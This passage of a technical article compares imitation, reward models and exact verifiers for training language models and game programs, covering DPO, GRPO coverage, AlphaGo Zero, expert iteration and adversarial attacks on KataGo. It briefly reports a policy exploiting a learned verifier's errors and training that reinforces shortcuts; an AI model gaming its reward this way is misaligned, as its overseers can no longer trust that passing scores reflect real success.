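3. The reinforcement learning stage maximises the expected score plus the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The solution gives each output a probability proportional to e^score. Since e^(ln 0.5) = 0.5, and likewise for the others, this stage returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy that the direct method had already found.

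The theorem assumes that both stages find the exact optimum. In practice, DPO also penalises distance from the starting model. A second theorem covers that case, but it also assumes that the available policies include the best of all possible policies.

SPIN trains a model to prefer reference outputs to its own samples, without checking the samples. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a linear version of SPIN, the samples do not change the average update, leaving it the same as in SFT on the reference outputs. The samples add the same term as reinforcement learning in which every output scores 1, so this term favours no output over any other.

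The equivalence between the direct and two-stage methods did not hold when they tested it. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same human preferences, loss and settings. The reward model differed from the policy only in its final layer. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest scores became a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

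| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct method | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct method, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Two-stage method, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage method, starting from the directly trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, using the reward model added 9.6 points to a policy already trained on the same preferences, while a second pass over those preferences added 2.5. The test used 600 posts, so sampling error alone is about two points.

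Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the training set with new posts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the training pairs came from one model, when it should have disappeared if the cause was reward models gaining from more varied data. Reward models did generalise better to unfamiliar outputs than policies used as reward models, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which a theory about unfamiliar outputs does not explain.

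### A simple verifier narrows the search

They favour the generation-verification gap as the explanation and illustrate it with a maze. A reward model can recognise a good route just by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, and a few examples can teach that rule. A policy that produces good routes needs the right direction at every square, so the data must cover every square.

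A reward model and a policy can differ in this way even when they are the same kind of network. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. If the preferences follow a simple rule, the first stage can learn it from little data. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas the direct method searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing, the two-stage method gives the same result as fitting the policy directly within this smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction on the direct method.

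The policy and the reward model also contain equivalent information in principle, but it is easier to get a reward model from a policy than the other way around. A policy's probabilities directly give a score for any output, whereas getting a policy from a reward model requires setting the probability of each next token to reflect the scores of all the ways the text could continue. The two-stage method uses computation to derive the policy from the reward model, while the direct method has to infer the policy from the preference data.

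Several experiments fit the explanation. In one of them, a reward model chose the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion, even when the policy that wrote the summaries had 6.9 billion. Making the policy larger, however, did improve the results. Judging summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks with little or no generation-verification gap. They first cut the summaries to two words, so that choosing a good summary involved almost no planning. The directly trained model won 21.9% of comparisons, and adding the reward model raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points. With full summaries, the gain was 9.6 points for a model of the same size.

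They then made verification harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a hidden human-written one. An exact verifier would need the text of every hidden summary, and anyone with that text could easily write a perfect answer. The directly trained model scored 0.354, the two-stage method 0.352, and a second pass of direct training 0.358.

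Both results match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L test has another possible explanation. A reward model without access to the hidden summaries cannot learn the metric well, and a poor reward model would not help, whatever the reason good ones do. The theory also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, since enough data would determine the policy everywhere. In the experiments, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied, so closing it, if that is possible, would take more data than was available.

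### What an external verifier adds

Unlike a reward model fitted to existing data, a proof checker or an answer key can give a verdict on a new output that depends on facts found nowhere in the demonstrations. The data processing inequality therefore does not prevent the verdict from adding information.

In the earlier example, every demonstration fitted both the strict and the lenient rule. If the learner answers 1 and a verifier rejects it, that single verdict rules out the lenient rule. A verifier can also accept an answer better than anything the demonstrator would write.

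*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of data in a common setting. An imitator receives n correct solutions from an expert. A second learner sees no expert solutions, but writes n solutions itself and receives a score for each. From these scores it learns a set of verifiers that all fit the scores well. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across that set, which protects it against errors in any one verifier.

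The score rewards speed as well as correctness. Each solution has a budget of H tokens and earns a point for every token from the moment it contains the right answer. With a budget of 1,000, finding the answer at token 400 earns about 600 points, and never finding it earns zero. The comparison rests on three main conditions:

- The starting model is heterogeneous, which means that its solutions to the same problem vary widely in how soon they reach the answer. The formal measure adds up, over all tokens, the variance in the expected score that comes from the choice of the next token.
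- The starting model is anti-concentrated. On every problem, it has at least some fixed probability c of beating its own average score by a set margin.
- The expert is the best policy within a limited distance of the starting model.

Under these conditions, Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every imitation method falls short of the expert by an amount of order H/√n. The learner with the verifier falls short by at most order H/(c × n), ignoring logarithms. If H and n are both 10,000 and c is 0.25, these expressions give 100 points and 4 points. If H and n both rise to 40,000, the expressions give 200 and 4. So if the data grows in proportion to the budget, the learner with the verifier stays close to the expert while the imitator falls further behind.

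This is compatible with the bound from Foster and colleagues, which did not depend on the length of the task. Their bound assumed a limited total reward, whereas here the total can grow to H. The growing disadvantage of imitation therefore depends on using a score that rewards speed. Setlur and colleagues argue that the difference is not only about speed, because with large budgets an expert close to the starting model can keep improving only by solving additional problems.

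The third condition leaves out a common reason to imitate: a much stronger teacher can write solutions the starting model would almost never produce. Setlur and colleagues also divide methods with and without verification differently from usual. They count SFT on filtered answers as verifier-free because the learner sees only successes, even though a check selected those answers.

The first test of the theory was an artificial task in which a small model, GPT-2 XL, had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens that depended on the question. SFT on the model's own correct answers fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget became large, when the learned verifier grew less accurate and the policy exploited the verifier's errors. When the starting model's solutions varied little, SFT did better than reinforcement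 learning.

Experiments on MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared two methods using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One was SFT on long solutions, each assembled from several failed attempts and a correct one. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which a learned verifier picks one of N answers. Best-of-N matched SFT with about an eighth of the tokens per problem, or with about a sixth of the training data. SFT again did better on problems whose solutions varied little, but these were a minority. The results support the value of verification but are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because best-of-N does not train the policy.

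### Coverage decides whether learning starts

The probability c in this guarantee depends on how often the model succeeds. On MATH, about a quarter of the model's correct solutions beat the average by the required margin, so Setlur and colleagues estimate c at a quarter of the model's accuracy. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, c would be 0.0025, and the bound on the shortfall would be 100 times as large as for a problem it always solves.

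GRPO depends on coverage in a similar way. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 samples contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of groups provide no training signal, so the model must write about 108 answers on average to get one group it can learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. At one in a million, the model needs about 62,500 groups on average to get one that does.

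Learning speeds up once it has started. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from 15% to 81%. Two problems that look almost impossible at first can therefore have very different outcomes, depending on whether the first few successes appear within the training budget.

Long solutions make coverage harder because the probabilities of their steps multiply. If one mistake ruins the solution, a model that gets each step right 63% of the time completes ten steps about 1% of the time and twenty steps about 0.01% of the time. Coverage is better if the model can recover from mistakes or if several routes lead to the answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes a related distinction between covering complete texts and covering final answers. A check on the final answer requires only the second kind of coverage, and a model may reach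 the right answer often even if it gives any particular solution a tiny probability.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of coverage directly. One experiment rewarded models for producing a particular quotation. Models that gave the quotation too little probability at the start, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, did not learn it at all. In another experiment, a model first trained on the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches with reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

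The second experiment also shows how imitation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. A few demonstrations can raise a solution's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, where sampling can find it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which comes from research on control tasks, measures this preparation as coverage, γ. A policy with coverage γ needs about 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to try the demonstrator's actions, so a policy with γ = 0.1 needs about ten times as many. Reinforcement learning has to draw these extra samples before it can match the demonstrator.

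Researchers do not yet know how much coverage reinforcement learning needs. *The Coverage Principle* proves that best-of-N sampling needs good coverage to succeed, but its theorems do not establish the minimum for reinforcement learning, which can change the policy during training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view, based partly on pass@k measurements, that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of successful behaviour already present in the starting model.

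### When successes teach the wrong steps

A model may produce many successful answers and still fail to learn the right method, because a check on the final answer gives no direct information about which steps were responsible. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyse this problem in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, using a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs. The model chooses one skill at each of S steps and must learn the right sequence from checks on the final output.

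Whether training favours a skill at a given step depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ratio = probability of success if the model chooses the skill / probability of success if it does not.

Training makes a skill more likely if the ratio of the success rate with the skill to the success rate without it is above 1, and less likely if the ratio is below 1. Suppose answers succeed 30% of the time with a certain skill at step 5 and 20% of the time without it. The ratio is 1.5, so training makes the skill more likely even though 70% of the answers that use it fail.

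Barzilai and colleagues prove that training converges to the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. This condition must hold for the starting policy and every policy that is at least as likely to choose the correct skill at each step. The number of updates grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a solution twice as long takes about four times as many updates. It also grows in proportion to 1 + 1/α and is larger when the correct skills start with a low probability.

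The condition holds if each wrong choice reduces the chance of success independently of the others. For example, if a model recovers from any wrong choice with probability 0.5, α is at least 1 for solutions of any length. However, the theorem's quadratic growth is in the number of updates, and the training procedure resamples each question until an answer succeeds, so poor coverage can still require many attempts. If the model in this example begins by choosing correctly half the time, its success rate on a 50-step solution is 0.75⁵⁰, and the first success takes about 1.8 million attempts on average.

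Parity problems fail for a different reason. The input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model decides at each position whether to include the number. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are also correct. For a model that starts by choosing at random, this makes α equal to 1/2^(d − 1), or about one in 524,000 for a list of 20 numbers. About half of the model's answers pass the check at the start, but passing gives almost no information about the right subset. Earlier work that Barzilai and colleagues cite shows that models can learn parities efficiently from examples that include the intermediate steps, so demonstrations have a large advantage over verdicts here. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that this extreme case is typical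 of reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely.

Training can also settle on a method that works only some of the time. In another example, the question is either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must write two more digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either question but accepts "2, 2" only after question 1, so the best policy always writes "1, 1".

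Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each position. If it writes 1 in one position, it succeeds when it also writes 1 in the other, which has probability p. If it writes 2, it succeeds when it also writes 2 in the other position and the question is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p > (1 − p)/2, that is, if p > 1/3.

Training takes a model that starts at p = 0.4 from a 34% success rate to 100%. A model that starts at p = 0.3 has almost the same initial success rate, 33.5%, but training moves it to "2, 2", where it succeeds 50% of the time. The verifier makes no mistakes in either case. SFT on "1, 1" would raise p from either starting point.

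The trap arises because the simplified model chooses its skills by position, so it cannot treat the two questions differently. A language model could treat them differently, and only "1, 1" would earn it a reward on question 2. But the same trap can occur with real questions that a language model does not distinguish well. If a shortcut succeeds on some of them and the correct method is still unreliable, the shortcut can have the higher success rate, and training will then reinforce it.

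### How much one verdict can teach

A pass or fail verdict also contains far less information than a demonstration. If the model solves a problem half the time, the verdict carries one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the model solves it 1% of the time, the verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the same.

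*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, bounds how much information policy-gradient training can get from the reward. Each update is a direction, which depends on the text the model wrote, multiplied by the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so a single attempt cannot provide more information about the reward than the advantage does. For a pass or fail verdict, this is about one bit, whether the attempt has 100 tokens or 100,000. If the model never succeeds, the verdict is always the same and provides no information.

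The article puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around one bit per token, so memorising a 5,000-token demonstration in SFT could take about 5,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without prior SFT, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. About 1,060 such demonstrations could contain as much.

Schulman and colleagues tested an implication of this estimate using LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. One of their reinforcement learning runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest version of LoRA added about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, which should be more than enough to store that information. Training only these added parameters worked as well as training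 the full model. In SFT on larger datasets, small versions of LoRA fell behind, as expected if demonstrations contain more information to store.

Comparing the number of bits exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations. Many of a demonstration's bits describe its wording, which may not affect whether the answer is right, while the verdict is entirely about correctness. The one-bit limit also applies only to a particular kind of training. Thinking Machines point out, for example, that an algorithm could learn more from each attempt by also predicting what it observes along the way.

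It is still unclear how reinforcement learning can change a model so much with so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this problem for attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score. Part of the answer may be that selecting a behaviour takes much less information than describing it. Ten bits are enough to select one of 1,024 methods that a model can already carry out, even if describing that method in writing would take thousands of bits.

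## Game-playing systems trained on human games, search and results

Board games supply both training signals in large amounts. Online servers hold millions of recorded human games, which provide reference moves to imitate, and the rules determine who won, so the result of a game can serve as an exact reward. Go was long the hardest classic board game for computers. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation.

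### AlphaGo: human moves first, then results

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A policy network first learned to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from an online server. It correctly predicted 57.0% of moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

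The developers then copied this network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. It played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. As in GRPO, every move in a game got the same credit. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network, with neither using search. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program, while the best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

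AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games, the network memorised them, because the positions within one game are nearly identical and share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The developers replaced the human games with 30 million positions from self-play, each taken from a different game, and the error became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

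During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations but focuses mostly on the promising ones. The policy network suggested which moves to explore, and the imitation network worked better for this than the stronger network trained on results. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. However, self-play by the stronger network gave better training data for estimating the winner.

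AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. One of its moves against Lee, Move 37, went against centuries of conventional wisdom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the move as evidence that training on rewards can find strategies without human precedent. AlphaGo Lee had begun by copying humans, but this did not confine it to human ideas.

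### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind's next system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues present it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its single network starts with random parameters. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps.

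1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that have high values so far, moves with a high p and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the forecast to the averages of the moves that led there.
2. Better moves attract more simulations. The share of simulations that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does.
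3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. In the first 30 moves it draws each move at random according to π, for variety, and after that it plays the move with the most simulations.
4. The rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
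6. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over and produces the next 25,000 games.

The loss in step 5 is

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of (π × log p) + c × (sum of squared parameters).

The last term only discourages extreme parameter values. To illustrate the others, suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the search gives them 400, 1,120 and 80 of its 1,600 simulations, π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. For the simple softmax policy in the primes example, a training step would change the moves' values in the proportions −0.35, +0.40 and −0.05. If v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v.

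The middle term is an imitation loss that trains the network to match the search's move probabilities, π. If π gave all its probability to one move, the term would be the negative logarithm of the network's probability for that move, as in SFT. The term does not include the game's result, z, so the network learns to match the search even in games it loses. The result affects the policy indirectly, because training on it makes the network's forecasts more accurate, which improves later searches.

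This arrangement gets more training signal from each game than a policy gradient does. A game of 200 moves has one result but provides 200 search targets, each covering every legal move.

Self-play also avoids much of the coverage problem that affects RLVR. Every game of Go between two random players still has a winner and a loser, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into p at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that every move has some chance of being tried.

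### Expert iteration, the general form

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the same kind of loop independently and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which provides positions of the kind it actually reaches.
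2. The expert searches from each of these positions and produces a target, such as the share of simulations each move received.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's future searches, which makes the expert stronger.

If the learner keeps the data from all rounds and skips step 4, the method becomes DAgger, which relies on a fixed expert. A fixed expert's skill limits how well its imitators can perform, and step 4 removes that limit.

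Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After several rounds of DAgger, the network roughly matched that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Guidance doubled the time each search took, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. The next network could therefore learn from a much stronger player.

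The form of the training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of simulations the search gave each move. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, a lead that corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. When two moves are almost equally good, the second target barely penalises the network for preferring the one the search did not choose, so it is less likely than a single reference to count a good alternative as an error.

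Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with reinforcement learning from game results alone, the method that had improved AlphaGo's policy network. Expert iteration produced stronger players when both methods started from the same imitation network and used the same number of network evaluations. It was also more stable, with little variation between its five training runs. They attribute the stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so does not overfit to the current opponent. Their final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, the most recent publicly available champion program, with each program running 10,000 search iterations per move.

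Both the search and the network's ability to copy it limit how fast the loop improves. If the search finds no better moves than the network would choose on its own, the training targets offer no improvement. If the network cannot reproduce the moves the search finds, its guidance for the next search barely improves.

### Human games and self-play on the same network

DeepMind tested the value of human games by training a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on games from the KGS server. The loss had the same form, but the target move probabilities, π, were set to 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for all others. The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training.

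After three days, the human-trained network was still the better predictor of professional players' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0%. By the measure that imitation optimises, the weaker player was ahead. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These are the figures in the paper's table, although its main text reports the opposite ranking.)

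The comparison keeps the architecture fixed but changes several other things. The human-trained network learned from a fixed archive of amateur games, while the self-taught network learned from 4.9 million new games, which took far more computation to produce. The self-taught network's targets covered all legal moves instead of a single move. The human-trained network also gave game results only a hundredth of the weight in its loss, to avoid memorising them. The result therefore supports the whole self-play training loop over copying amateurs, but doesn't show how much each part contributed.

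AlphaGo Zero's match results are harder to interpret because it also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 using 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. In a separate test on identical data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but was first trained to imitate human games. A deeper version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Master also kept handcrafted inputs and fast simulated games from AlphaGo Lee, so its initial training on human games is only one possible reason it lost. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting with human data does not limit a system to human-level play if later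 training uses search and game results.

### Copying a search that stays fixed

The same method soon worked for other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) separately, starting with only the rules of each game. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8.

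These programs also search while they play, which accounts for much of their strength. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search if it learned from an existing engine. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates rather than the results of games. To play, the transformer evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

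The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit that produced the training data, had 2713. A gap of about 400 points means that the network would score less than 10% against its teacher. In a tournament between programs, Ruoss and colleagues obtained these ratings:

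| Player | What its network learned from | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | Its own searches in self-play | No | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | Results of self-play | No | 1992 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | Its own searches in self-play | No | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | Results of self-play | No | 2418 |
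| AlphaZero | Both of its signals above | Yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Estimates by an earlier Stockfish | Yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Both of its signals above | Yes | 2858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Without search, the network trained to imitate Stockfish does about as well as Leela's policy and better than either part of AlphaZero. This does not show which training signal is better, because the networks also differ in size, design and the information they receive about earlier moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) also notes that Ruoss and colleagues wanted to reproduce a search in a network, not to build the strongest player. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level with its policy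 alone.

Imitation can produce a very strong player if the references come from a very strong source. The policies in the table all learned from some kind of search, but Leela's search improved as its network did, while Stockfish's stayed the same. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong oracle to begin with and is unlikely to do much better than it.

Training on Stockfish's estimates for every move also worked better than training on its best move alone. Among smaller networks, the one that predicted the estimates solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% for the one that predicted only the best move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides about 29 estimates but only one best move.

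Stockfish's estimates gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network could therefore switch between winning plans without completing any, and it sometimes drew games it had been winning. Game results would have exposed this weakness. To prevent these draws, the developers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all appeared to have a winning chance above 99%.

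### StarCraft and Diplomacy

*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that relied on human games throughout its training. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game can take thousands of steps. A player that acts at random almost never builds a useful army, let alone attacks with one at the right time, so it can learn little from the final result.

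AlphaStar therefore started by imitating recorded human games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses then raised it above 99.8%. This stage still penalised the policy for moving far from human play and rewarded it for following the opening strategies of sampled human games, which kept it exploring a range of sensible strategies. Versions trained without human data were far weaker.

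Instead of using human games, developers can help a system explore by rewarding intermediate achievements, such as gaining resources. OpenAI's 2019 report *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a system trained this way that beat the world champions at Dota 2, another complex video game, without learning from human play. Its developers needed their own knowledge of the game to add these rewards.

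Diplomacy has seven players, who each control a European power, move at the same time, and can rarely advance without another player's support. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can ignore how humans play. With seven players there is no such guarantee, because a good move depends on what the others expect. Similarly, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but only if everyone else does the same.

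In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play alone to train a program for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The program was very strong in a two-player variant, but in the full game it did poorly against six programs that had learned from human games. One of those programs also did poorly against six copies of the self-taught one, so the self-taught program had learned a different set of conventions rather than simply failing to learn.

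Diplodocus, a 2022 system from many of the same researchers, combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. The human games provided useful information about the other players, though the rules still determined who won.

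### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, a correct result measures play only against a particular opponent. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains with a method like AlphaZero's and is far stronger than human players in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

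*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and was trained only on its own moves. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a threat KataGo does not detect until it is too late. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo in the same way.

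KataGo's network probably misjudged such positions because self-play rarely produced them, so the results of its training games did not correct the error. This is not reward hacking, since the rules scored those games correctly.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network running 65,536 simulations per move. This adversary again captured a ring, with a slightly different shape.

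They also tested two other repairs:

- They alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, though only 4% at 4,096 simulations.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. An adversary won 78% of games against this version at 65,536 simulations per move.

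The repairs made attacks harder but did not eliminate them. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem is self-play, because playing an opponent identical to itself may lead the learner to explore too little. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against more varied opponents, as AlphaStar did with a league that included programs designed to find each other's weaknesses.

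### What made learning without human games possible

Besides the final score, the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves and the exact position each move would produce, so its search could compute future positions without error. A program that advises customers has no comparable rule for what a customer will say next, so the quality of a search through imagined replies depends on how accurately the program predicts them.

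Each simulation used to look ahead must also be quick and take little computation. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in its first three days of training, assuming a self-play game lasts about 200 moves. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. That much practice would be impossible if each attempt required a laboratory experiment or an hour of a person's time.

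The result of a Go game also covers everything the developers cared about. A win by half a point counts as much as any other, and the winning moves don't need to be elegant or easy to follow. Other tasks may have exact rules for only part of what matters. For example, a program can pass its tests but be unreadable.

Finally, Go does not require players to share conventions, whereas a Diplomacy player who departs from them could lose allies. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to play variations that were previously unknown.

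Like games, formal mathematics has exact rules and a decisive result. DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to it, with a proof checker in place of the rules of a game.

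## Theorem provers trained against a proof checker

Mathematicians usually write proofs for human readers and leave out steps that those readers can fill in. A formal proof contains every step, in a language that a computer can check. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

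### What Lean checks

In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaProof, give a very small example. The statement is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

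∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the whole statement is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

Here hp is the proof of P and hq is the proof of Q. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the function returns an object of type Q ∧ P. The kernel would reject ⟨hp, hq⟩ because its first item is a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

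People rarely write these objects by hand. They use tactics, which are short commands that build the object step by step. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. A faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks the finished object.

This makes the kernel a stricter verifier than an answer key. The primes solution with two cancelling errors would fail at the first error if it were written as a formal proof.

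### Few human proofs, many human problems

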